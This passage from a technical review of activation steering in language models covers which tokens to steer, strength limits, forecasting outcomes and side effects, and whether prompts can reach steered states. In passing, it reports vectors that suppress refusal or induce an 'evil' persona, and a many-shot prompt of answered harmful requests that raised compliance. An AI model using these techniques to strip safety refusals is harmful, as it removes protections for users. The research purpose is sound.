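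The first and third rows give the cleanest comparison, because both sources contain the instruction and both vectors come from the last token. Adding the reply cuts the average success rate from 0.476 to 0.248. However, the model is also about to stop at the end of a finished reply, so the activation there may mostly reflect the ending. Averaging over the prompt and reply recovers most of the loss, and in Qwen it slightly outperforms the last token of the prompt. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, too, choosing a layer by d′ was least reliable for vectors from a reply's last token. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study of a few persona traits reached a different conclusion about source texts.

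An activation taken just before the target also reflects the chat format and the question. Ye and colleagues remove these effects by subtracting the activation for a matching text that has the same ending but nothing that calls for the target. They report that this works better than using positive examples alone or ordinary contrasting pairs.

### How a push reaches later tokens

The choice of which tokens to steer matters because information moves between positions only through attention. In an attention step, each position produces a query and compares it with keys from itself and every earlier position, each of which also supplies a value. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets in the average that the step adds to the residual stream.

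Pushing a token changes its keys and values in the layers that follow. This can change how much later tokens attend to it, and it changes the information they receive from it. Suppose a later token spreads its attention evenly over 20 prompt tokens, and each push changes its token's value by the same amount without changing the attention weights. Pushing one prompt token then moves the average by a twentieth as much as pushing all 20. If the later token gives the pushed token no weight, the push doesn't change the average.

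A prompt token before the last one therefore affects the reply only while later layers still attend to it. The last prompt token also affects the reply directly, because the model computes the reply's first token from that token's residual stream.

In their image experiment, Lee and colleagues steered only the tokens that showed the animal, and early layers worked best. This is probably because the model copies the animal's identity to later positions partway through the network, after which changing the image tokens no longer changes the answer. The best layer thus depends on the steered tokens as well as on the vector. Steering at a late layer can fail on the image tokens and still work on the token from which the model computes its next word.

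### Four placements, four limits on strength

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four common placements in Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. They built difference-in-means vectors for 100 concepts, always from the last prompt token, and steered replies of up to 32 tokens. For each placement, they capped the steering strength at the smallest value at which most outputs began to break down.

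| Steered tokens | Maximum strength, Gemma | Maximum strength, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

A strength of 5 is thus the limit for one placement and a tenth or a sixteenth of the limit for another. Researchers who tested only that strength might conclude that steering the whole prompt ruins the text and that steering its last token does nothing, when both results would be due to the strength rather than the placement.

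Steering strengths are hard to compare between papers, even when the placement is the same. Panickssery and colleagues ran their layer sweeps in the same Llama model with strengths of −1 and 1, adding the vector at every position after the prompt. Gao and colleagues set the limit at 80 for nearly the same placement. The vectors came from different texts and layers and may have had very different lengths, so a meaningful comparison would also require the lengths of the vectors and of the activations.

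The limit may be low for the whole prompt because steering every prompt token shifts the entire average that later tokens receive through attention. But the number of steered tokens can't be the full explanation, because steering up to 32 output tokens has the same limit as steering a single prompt token. Perhaps steering the whole prompt garbles the question, which steering the output leaves intact. The limits are also rough, since each one covers two different layers and a 32-token reply leaves little room for the text to deteriorate gradually.

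### The same push everywhere, or a push that varies

Most researchers give every steered token the same push. This needs no extra training, and it keeps steering behaviours, such as tone, that have to last for the whole reply. Its main drawback is that it also pushes tokens unrelated to the behaviour, which may damage the text for no gain.

A prompt's effect, by contrast, varies from token to token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had models write replies under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, then ran the same replies through the model without the instruction. The difference between a token's activations in the two runs is the prompt's push at that token. At layer 16 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama, this push was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others.

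They imitate the pattern by letting the activation set its own strength:

h → h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

Training fits w, b and v so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. If w · h + b is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, steering adds 2αv at the first token and nothing at the second.

The tests covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table gives the average trait score, out of 100, at the steering strength where the replies score 80 for coherence. All the vectors act at a single layer.

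| Vector | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, same strength everywhere | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained to match the prompt, same strength everywhere | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Trained to match the prompt, strength varies by token | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the strength varies, and varying it adds 10 to 12 points. In the Llama models, training the vector made a much larger difference than varying the strength. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered at every layer instead of one, most of the advantage of varying the strength disappeared. At the same coherence as prompted replies, the three models scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 with varying strength, and 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6 with constant strength. They suggest that the model's later layers redistribute a constant push to the appropriate tokens.

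The varying push had a much larger advantage on formatting instructions. Across four models, a constant push at one layer produced the requested format in 11% to 19% of replies, compared with 7% to 12% without steering. The varying push produced it in 55% to 66%. A format may depend on decisions at a few tokens, such as where to start a new section, which would make a push of the same size at every token a poor fit. In these tests, both versions were trained to make the correctly formatted reply more likely, not to match the prompted activations.

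At one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, a constant push scored 0.903 on AxBench and a varying push scored 0.900, on a scale from 0 to 2, when both were trained to reproduce the prompt's activations. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the constant push scored 0.311 and the varying push 0.367. The benefit of varying the strength therefore depends on the behaviour, the model and how the vector is trained.

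### One push at the end of the prompt

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, go further with Prefix Steering, which adds an existing vector only at the last prompt token and sometimes at the next few tokens. They start from the observation that a prompt also acts only at the beginning, yet affects the whole reply.

A theorem gives conditions under which pushing one existing token has exactly the same effect on an attention step as adding a prompt token. Suppose the existing token has weight 2 and value 3, and the added token would have weight 1 and value 9. Together they contribute a total weight of 3 and an average value of

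(2 × 3 + 1 × 9) / 3 = 5

The push has to give the existing token a weight of 3 and a value of 5. Later positions then receive the same information as if both tokens were present.

To hit both targets, the push must be able to change the weight without changing the value. Let W_Q, W_K and W_V be the matrices that turn an activation into a query, a key and a value. The theorem requires a direction z such that

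W_V z = 0 and (W_Q h) · (W_K z) ≠ 0

where h is the activation of the later token. Moving the existing token along z changes how well its key matches the query but leaves its value alone.

The result covers one attention head in one layer, with every other activation held fixed, and leaves out normalisation and the encoding of token positions. The required push depends on h, so a push computed for one later token is exact for another only if the difference between their queries leaves the relevant matches unchanged. Adding prompt tokens or steering more tokens tends to shrink the set of queries that meet this condition. When Zhu and Zhu measured the real attention steps in OLMo 3 7B, the errors grew with distance from this set and tended to grow with the number of tokens.

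A layer has many heads, and there may be no single push that works for all of them. The experiments on behaviour use difference-in-means vectors, which point only partly in the direction the theorem requires. The theorem makes it plausible that one push can act like a prompt, but it doesn't establish that these vectors do.

The behavioural tests cover two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks are refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. Zhu and Zhu tried nine layers and four strengths, and chose the setting that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's unsteered score on general questions or maths. Steering one or five tokens often gave much of the control of steering every token, with less damage to those scores, though steering every token gave stronger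 control in some cases. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and one answer format, while steering did better on refusal and the other format.

In the maths tasks, the final answer comes after a long stretch of reasoning, so the early steering affected text generated well after the steering had stopped. Later tokens may keep attending to the steered token, or steering may change the first words, which then guide the rest. In one example, the reply began with "Sorry" and continued as a refusal. The second explanation is plausible because Sinii and colleagues recovered most of one vector's gain by adding the word "To" to the prompt. Zhu and Zhu don't distinguish between the two explanations, but one could do so by giving the unsteered model the first few words of a steered reply and letting it continue.

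The four strengths also increase by a factor of ten at each step, from 0.01 to 10 times the average length of the activations. The best strength for steering every token may fall between two of them, so steering every token may work better than the comparison shows.

### Steering tokens at random

Which tokens are steered may not matter much, as long as enough of them are. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Coin Flip Per Token* by steering each token with a fixed probability, regardless of which token it was. Using directions from sparse autoencoders, they steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B away from toxic text or towards fear or sadness. In Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the effect. In the toxicity experiments on Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose with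 the share of tokens steered.

These comparisons hold the strength fixed, so steering half the tokens also halves the total steering applied. The vector may have been stronger than necessary, and steering every token at half the strength might have worked equally well. *A Coin Flip Per Token* also reports that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls, at least for fear, which suggests that strength and the number of steered tokens can partly substitute for each other.

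A second version flips one coin for the whole text and steers either the first tokens (32 or 64) or none. For fear in Llama, steering random tokens with p = 0.5 had about twice the effect of this version with 32 tokens. But the second version leaves half the texts unsteered. If those texts contribute nothing to the average, the effect in the steered half is about as large as with random tokens. The result is compatible with the claim that steering only the first tokens is enough.

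### Choosing tokens by content

In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), the same group asks whether some tokens are a better use of the same number of pushes. Each method may steer only a fixed share of tokens, and all methods use the same vector, layer and strength. The simpler of two new rules steers a token if its activation points least towards the target:

steer if h · u ≤ τ

Here u is the direction of the desired change, and researchers set the threshold τ so that the rule steers the permitted share.

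The other rule also considers recent tokens. It measures how far the current activation falls short of a target level, e, and keeps a running average of past shortfalls, ē. The probability of steering is

p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose p₀ = 0.2, κ₁ = 0.1 and κ₂ = 0.3, and each new shortfall makes up a quarter of the running average. After a single shortfall of 1, ē is 0.25 and the probability is about 38%. After four in a row, ē is 0.68 and the probability is about 51%. The rule therefore spends more pushes on a passage that keeps drifting than on one stray token.

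At the smallest permitted shares of steered tokens, the two rules moved the text two to three times as far as random choice or rules based on the model's uncertainty. The differences shrank as the share grew. With about half the tokens steered, the second rule achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect on the two emotions.

Steering half the tokens also kept the text closer to normal than steering all of them. When Gemma was steered away from toxicity, its perplexity on ordinary instructions was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. With half the tokens steered, it was 30.2 for random choice, 24.5 for the simpler rule and 23.9 for the rule with a memory. A judge preferred replies steered with the simpler rule to unsteered ones in 57% of comparisons, against 50% for random choice and 43% for steering every token.

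Comparing methods that steer the same share of tokens keeps the total push nearly equal, so the result is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters. The match isn't exact because the procedure rescales and clamps each activation after the push, which may shorten some pushes more than others.

*Right Token, Right Time* steers tokens that point away from the target. Heyman and Vandeputte argue that evening out the target's presence across tokens doesn't match what a prompt does, so they learn the pattern from prompted replies instead. A token such as a comma or the middle of a long word can point away from the target simply because the behaviour isn't relevant there, so the two methods might make opposite choices about whether to steer it.

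### A test at equal total push

The studies don't show how much of the benefit of steering fewer tokens comes from choosing better tokens and how much from steering less overall. Researchers would have to compare placements with the same total amount of steering, but simply summing the lengths of the added vectors doesn't work for a single token. If each of 128 tokens gets a vector 10% as long as its activation, the total is 12.8 activation lengths, which would overwhelm the original activation if it were all added to one token.

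Zhu and Zhu offer a better conversion for that case. Suppose several tokens receive a push at strength λ. The strength β that gives roughly the same attention output when only one of them receives it is

β = λ × (attention weight on all the steered tokens) / (attention weight on the one token)

Suppose four tokens have weights of 1, 1, 2 and 4, which total 8, and each is pushed with strength λ = 0.5. A single push that matches them needs a strength of 1 at the token with weight 4, or 4 at a token with weight 1. When pushes at 128 tokens in OLMo 3 7B were compared with a single push at various strengths, the predicted strength gave the closest match on average. The formula equates attention outputs, not behaviour, and the weights change from one later token to the next.

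A decisive experiment would use one model, one layer and replies of a fixed length. It would compare six placements: every output token, a random half, a half chosen by content, strengths that vary from token to token as they do under a prompt, the last prompt token, and the five tokens starting there. Researchers would equalise the sum of the pushes for the first four, so that 20% at half the tokens counts the same as 10% at all of them, and use the attention formula for the last two. They would repeat the comparison at five total strengths, measuring both the behaviour and the model's accuracy on unrelated tasks.

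If steering a random half of the tokens at double strength worked as well as steering every token, only the total steering strength would matter. If a half chosen by content worked better than a random half, that would confirm that some tokens are better targets. An advantage for the last prompt token would favour steering early. The experiment should include vectors built from the end of the prompt and vectors built from whole replies, because Ye and colleagues steered only generated tokens, and their ranking of vector sources may not hold when other tokens are steered. With 100 prompts, the experiment requires 6,000 replies for each model and behaviour.

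## The case that steering outcomes can be forecast

After choosing a vector, a layer and the tokens to steer, researchers usually generate replies to see the effect. A forecast would save much of that work. It is now possible to usefully forecast a vector's average effect, whether a particular attempt will succeed, and the side effects on other behaviours, though these forecasts don't predict the text itself.

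Some measures that help to choose a layer can also forecast average steering outcomes. The index d′ indicates which datasets will steer well, but *Sweep Less, Steer More* found that the related score for single replies mostly failed in free text. Billa's logit-lens measure indicates which concepts will steer, provided each has a known target word.

The type of behaviour is a rougher guide to how well steering will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports average steering scores of 90.8 for personality traits, 71.3 for misaligned behaviour, 67.1 for persona archetypes and 51.4 for imitating public figures. Prompting Llama 3.1 8B to imitate public figures scored 89.1. The suggested reason is that steering can strengthen a disposition more easily than it can supply knowledge that isn't already active.

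### How token probabilities change with strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how the output changes as the steering strength α grows, in a model much simpler than a transformer. The model stores one vector h for each context in its training data, and a matrix W converts that vector into logits. Steering adds αv to h, where v is a difference-in-means vector, so the logits change from Wh to W(h + αv), with no further layers between the steered vector and W.

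The theory also simplifies language by treating every token as belonging to exactly one concept and every context as containing tokens from only one concept. In this setting, a token is more likely after contexts that share its concept than after others. Taimeskhanov and his co-authors also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match those in the training data.

Each token then has a fixed log-odds score, M. This is the average logarithm of the token's probability after the positive contexts, minus the same average after the negative contexts. Because W is linear and logits are log-probabilities plus a constant, adding αv raises each token's logit by αM, apart from a shift that is the same for every token. Softmax ignores that shift. A token whose probability was p before steering now has the probability

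p · exp(αM) / Σ p′ · exp(αM′)

where the sum runs over all tokens.

Suppose a model can complete "I feel" with only three words. After the negative contexts, the probabilities are 2% for "ecstatic", 10% for "happy" and 88% for "tired". After the positive contexts, they are 16%, 40% and 44%. The ratios are 8, 4 and ½, so each unit of strength multiplies the three probabilities by these numbers, before softmax rescales them to add up to 100%. At a strength of 2, for example, the rescaled probability of "happy" is

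(0.10 × 4²) / (0.02 × 8² + 0.10 × 4² + 0.88 × (½)²) = 1.6 / 3.1 ≈ 52%

The table starts from the probabilities after the negative contexts.

| Strength | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "tired" | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10% | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 16% | 40% | 44% | 56% |
| 2 | 41% | 52% | 7% | 93% |
| 3 | 61% | 38% | 1% | 99% |
| 4 | 76% | 24% | under 1% | over 99% |

"Happy" is a target word, yet its probability peaks at about 53%, near a strength of 1.8, then falls as the probability of "ecstatic" rises. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering raises that average until it exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M.

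Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this rise and fall holds for every token whose M is neither the highest nor the lowest. Off-target tokens peak at lower strengths than target tokens. The total probability of the target concept never falls as α increases, and it follows an S-shaped curve, as in the last column. So there should be a useful range of strengths where the target concept dominates but the model can still produce any of several words.

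The theory also predicts how much steering worsens the model's predictions, measured by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the actual next token. For small strengths α, cross-entropy rises by about ½ · Var(M) · α², with the variance averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly doubles the gain in the target's probability but quadruples the rise in cross-entropy. Steering can't lower a perfectly trained model's cross-entropy on its training data, because the model already predicts that data as well as possible.

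### How well the theory fits real models

Real transformers have more layers after the one where the steering vector is added, and they normalise the activation before the output. For very large α, the original activation becomes negligible next to αv, and normalisation leaves only the direction of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering every prompt token then makes the logits approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt. Researchers can use the theory to forecast all the next-token probabilities in this limit, but the steered model is useless there because it ignores its prompt.

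They tested the theory on 12 concepts in eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen. Among the tokens that became most likely under strong steering, most showed the predicted rise and fall, but a few kept rising. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths.

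The S-shaped curve was less consistent. Each curve was based on 32 sampled replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength, with a judge model checking each reply for the concept. The curves were more erratic for early layers and in Llama 2. In a small Gemma model, the curve for "evil" had a false early peak because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of that peak.

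The original judging prompt also accepted any word related to the concept, even in a meaningless sentence. The curve can therefore keep rising after the replies become useless, so it forecasts how often the concept appears rather than how often steering succeeds.

Steering the final layer made the tokens with extreme log-odds dominate, as the theory predicts, but steering intermediate layers generally didn't. At the middle layers that researchers usually steer, the theory forecasts the shape of the curves, but its log-odds don't reliably identify which tokens will dominate. It also doesn't give the best steering strength in advance, because the peaks depend on the prompt.

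### 1.4 million steered replies

To forecast single outcomes, researchers need many examples of success and failure. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1.42 million steered replies for *When is Your LLM Steerable?*. It combines 150 concepts with 50 everyday instructions in three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B). They used difference-in-means vectors at 45 strengths and probe vectors at 18. Probe vectors are the weights of a linear classifier trained to recognise the concept.

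GPT-5-nano labelled each reply as under-steered, successful or over-steered. A successful reply answered the instruction coherently and showed the concept. Three people checked 600 replies, and their agreement with the labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

As strength increased, under-steering fell and over-steering rose steadily, so success rose and then fell. This fits the theory if coherence breaks down while the concept is still becoming more common. The next table gives the percentage of successful replies across all strengths tried. Fan and colleagues excluded concept-instruction pairs where the unsteered reply counted as a success.

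| Model and vector | All concepts | Surface features | Discourse | Personas, topics and framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, difference-in-means | 18.7 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen, probe | 10.7 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma, difference-in-means | 22.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma, probe | 23.2 | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama, difference-in-means | 16.1 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama, probe | 18.4 | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

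These low rates are averages over 45 steering strengths. A concept that worked for every instruction at nine of those strengths would have a success rate of only 20%, even though a well-chosen strength would always succeed. But the average success rate was low at every strength, because the useful range differed so much between concepts. Some went from under-steering to over-steering within a narrow range, while others had a wide range of usable strengths. The useful range also varied between instructions, but less.

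Steering toward surface features, such as emojis, capital letters or exactly three bullet points, succeeded about half as often as steering toward the other concepts. Fan and colleagues suggest that linear vectors capture such features less well than they capture meaning. Some also require the model to count or stop at the right moment, which may need steering that varies by token, as formatting did in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests.

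Usable strengths also differed between vectors and models. In Qwen and Gemma, probe vectors needed strengths about 20 times as large as difference-in-means vectors. In Llama, probe vectors needed less than a twentieth of the strength they needed in the other two models. Differences in vector length may explain much of this, but a strength that works in one model is still a poor guide to what will work in another, even when the vectors are made the same way.

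### A forecast from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues then trained a predictor, SteerBoost, to forecast the label before the model finishes its reply. The steered model first writes up to six tokens. The same prompt and tokens then go through the model again without steering. Since the text is identical in both runs, any difference in activations comes from the steering vector.

SteerBoost compares the two runs at the first, second, fourth and sixth tokens, and at seven layers from the steered one to 15 layers later. If h is the unsteered activation and h̃ the steered one, its main features are:

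- the cosine similarity between h̃ and the steering vector;
- the length of the change, h̃ − h;
- the cosine similarity between h̃ and h;
- the cosine similarity between the change and the steering vector.

Other features measure how these quantities vary from token to token, along with the steering strength and the vector's length. At the steered layer, the change is exactly αv, so its similarity to v is 1. If the change is (2, 0) there and (1, 1) five layers later, its similarity to v has fallen to 0.71 because the layers in between have rotated it by 45 degrees. The predictor thus uses some of the information that matters on the later-layers view, without computing a Jacobian.

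A series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, combines the features into a probability for each label. Fan and colleagues trained this model on 120 of the concepts, then tested it on new instructions for those concepts and on the 30 concepts left out of training.

They score the forecasts by macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of forecasts of that label that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the predictor finds. F1 combines the two:

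F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. If 60% of replies were over-steered, a predictor that always forecast over-steering would be right 60% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.25.

Forecasts for difference-in-means vectors had a macro-F1 of about 0.80 on known concepts and about 0.72 on new ones, although a more detailed breakdown gives 0.69 to 0.72 for new concepts. Forecasts for probe vectors scored lower, at 0.68 to 0.74 on known concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on new ones.

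Over-steering, where the reply becomes incoherent, was the easiest outcome to forecast, with a recall of 87% to 93%. Success, where the concept appears, was the hardest, and the predictor misclassified 20% to 37% of successful replies as under-steered.

Part of the score on known concepts requires no information about the model's response. A version that used only the strength and the vector's length reached 0.70 in Qwen, 0.68 in Gemma and 0.78 in Llama with difference-in-means vectors. It could probably identify each concept by its vector's length and learn which strengths worked. This shortcut is less useful on new concepts, where its scores fell to 0.56, 0.52 and 0.64. Used alone, the features that compare the two runs at each token reached 0.71 to 0.72 on new concepts, so the early activations contain information that carries over to them.

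Most of that information comes from the first two tokens, which, with difference-in-means vectors, accounted for more than 75% of the importance of token-specific features in the trees. The direction of the change mattered more than its size. The researcher still has to apply the vector to get these tokens, so this forecast can't be made before steering. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes that these forecasts apply within one fixed chat context, so they don't show how the same vector would affect an agent that uses tools over many steps.

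### How much search the forecast saves

SteerBoost can be used to choose a steering strength for each combination of instruction and concept. It uses a few tokens to forecast the outcome at every candidate strength, then ranks the strengths by their probability of success. The model writes a full reply at each strength, in that order, until the judge accepts one.

With at most 20 full replies per combination, this search reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search over all strengths while generating about 11% as many tokens, including the short openings that SteerBoost needs. The results were only slightly worse for new concepts.

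Some of the token saving comes from stopping at the first success, which needs no predictor. The published ratios imply that a search that starts at the weakest strength and stops at the first success uses a little over a quarter of the tokens of the exhaustive search. SteerBoost uses about 60% fewer tokens than that simpler search. The judge still has to check the full replies, and an instruction that fails at every strength will also fail with SteerBoost.

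### Side effects of sparse-autoencoder features

The side effects of steering can be forecast to some degree before any steering is done. Duan (2026) studied this in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, using vectors from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a list of thousands of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature with its own direction in the residual stream, and steering with a feature means adding that direction.

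Duan sampled 300 features in each of four models and added each feature's direction at the last token of many Wikipedia passages. Duan used two measures of side effects, stability and collateral spread. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the change in logits on one passage and the average change over all passages. Collateral spread is the number of other features disturbed at a later layer, divided by the size of the change in logits.

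The forecasts use only properties that Duan could compute without steering. These properties include how close the feature's direction lies to other features' directions, which features tend to be active together, and how strongly the direction affects the logits when passed straight to the output layer. The forecasts had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with measured stability, using the version that penalises reversals. They had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.63 with the measured number of disturbed features, before dividing by the size of the effect.

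In a further test, Duan ranked unseen features by their forecast and steered with the best and the worst on new passages.

| Model | Stability, best group | Stability, worst group | Spread, best group | Spread, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

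The differences in stability and spread were both statistically significant in GPT-2, but only the difference in stability was significant in Pythia, and only the difference in spread was significant in Gemma and Llama. The most useful predictor also varied by model. Duan concludes that the procedure carries over to new models but that no single property does. The forecast covers disturbances to features inside the network, which may not visibly change the reply.

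### Side effects on other behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen model towards behaviours from a list of 67, such as conciseness, initiative and refusal. To measure side effects, they had a judge score every reply for all 67 behaviours, using about 128,000 replies per model. Between a third and a half of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically a change of 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4.

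Many researchers check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. This can't work in general, because cosine similarity is symmetric, while steering towards A can affect B differently from how steering towards B affects A. In the smaller Gemma, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Even the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects.

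The alternative by Ong and colleagues uses a steering vector v for the behaviour they steer and a probe r for the behaviour they want to forecast. The probe is a direction trained to recognise that behaviour in ordinary replies. A matrix T, also fitted to ordinary replies, estimates how an activation at the steered layer will look a few layers later. The forecast is

side effect of A on B ≈ (T v_A) · r_B

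Suppose T leaves vectors unchanged, with v_A = (1, 0), r_A = (1, −1), v_B = (0, 1) and r_B = (1, 1). Steering towards A is then forecast to strengthen B (a forecast of 1), while steering towards B is forecast to weaken A (a forecast of −1). The cosine similarity between the two steering vectors is zero, which would suggest no side effect in either direction.

Fitting the probes and the matrix took only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model. For the 10% of side effects with the strongest forecasts, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The tests covered the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably.

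The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behaviour changes, rather than on which vector causes the change. A behaviour's average response to other vectors identified the largest effects better than the formula did, but measuring that average requires steering. The formula's rankings of side effects correlated with the measured rankings at only 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for ordinary cosine similarity. Repeated measurements agreed at 0.79 to 0.91, so measurement noise explains little of the shortfall. Ong and colleagues attribute most of it to the probes, because replacing the estimated shift in activations with the real one hardly improved the forecasts.

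## The case that a steering vector does not determine the output

Forecasts of average effects and success rates do not show how much of a single reply can be predicted. With greedy decoding and exact arithmetic, the model, prompt, vector, location and strength together determine every token. The sceptical case is that there is still no simple rule for predicting the text from the vector, and that the only general way to find out what a vector does to a reply is to generate it.

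Three claims support this case: a vector's effect depends on the input, steering puts the model into internal states it never reaches in normal use, and small early differences grow as the model generates text.

A steering vector's effect depends on the input because the downstream Jacobian changes with the activation. This rules out predicting the output from the vector alone, but not from the vector and the prompt together. If steering puts the model in unfamiliar internal states, any prediction based on its unsteered behavior would be less reliable. Each generated token also depends on the ones before it, so changes would compound and limit predictions of the wording even if researchers knew exactly how the vector changed the first token.

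### Steered states that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether any prompt could put a model into the same internal state as steering does. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space. Here the function takes a prompt and returns the activation at a given layer and token position. A model with a finite context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions, and no prompt produces the states between them.

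Mishra and colleagues prove that a difference-in-means vector almost surely moves the activation into one of these gaps. For any two different prompts, the steered activation on one equals the unsteered activation on the other with probability zero. A vector built to match another prompt's activation can do so at one token, but the match almost surely fails at the next.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. It must therefore be either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of choices of weights that has no volume, and random weights fall in that set with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one choice of weights for which the distance is positive.

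The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and finitely many steps of gradient descent. It also assumes exact real numbers, whereas actual models round every number. Among the contrasting examples, at least one positive and one negative example must differ in length, and no position may hold the same token in all the positive examples or in all the negative ones. Mishra and colleagues consider both conditions realistic. Chat prompts break the second condition as stated, because they all begin with the same formatting tokens, but a different construction in the proof would probably give the same conclusion.

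The paper also reports experiments on three small chat models: a Llama and a Gemma with 1 billion parameters each, and a Qwen with half a billion. One vector suppressed refusal and the other induced an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. An algorithm called SipIt recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn and keeping the one that matches. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time.

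Mishra and colleagues then accepted the nearest token instead of requiring an exact match. This usually returned the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. Without steering, the recovered prompts produced ordinary replies.

### Why an unreachable state can still be predictable

The theorem alone doesn't make steered outputs unpredictable, because it concerns only exact equality. It applies equally to a vector that ruins the text and to one a billionth as long as the activation, which would hardly change any logit. Suppose prompts can set one number in an activation only to multiples of 0.01, and steering moves it from 0.50 to 0.6234. No prompt produces 0.6234, but some prompt produces 0.62. If a token's logit changes by at most 2 per unit of this number, its logit at 0.62 is within 0.0068 of its steered value.

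Whether real prompts come that close has to be tested, and Mishra and colleagues leave that to future work. Their experiments give some reason for doubt, because the nearest state they found usually belonged to the original prompt, which doesn't produce the steered behaviour. But SipIt considers only prompts of the same length and fixes each token before trying the next, so it could miss a longer prompt that comes closer.

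One test of longer prompts put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model became much more likely to answer, yet its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Quite different activations can therefore lead to similar behaviour. This counts against treating steering as a substitute for prompting, but it also means that predicting behaviour doesn't require an exact match between activations.

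An unnatural state can still be easy to predict. For example, Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed the limit of extreme steering strength, where the prompt no longer affects the model's output.

### Straight lines through curved sets of activations

A more specific version of the second claim is that natural activations lie on curved surfaces, or manifolds, and that steering in a straight line moves them off those surfaces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 28 of 32. The model answered simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday.

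They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months, but has two ends for letters and ages. They then moved the activation at the last prompt token from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve, and recorded the next-token probabilities at each step.

Along the curve, the most probable answer changed in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-neighbouring answers, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes gained more probability than any single answer.

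If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday doesn't clearly represent any day. It is only 0.22 from the centre, 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and 1.22 from Saturday. The halfway point along the circle would be 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday.

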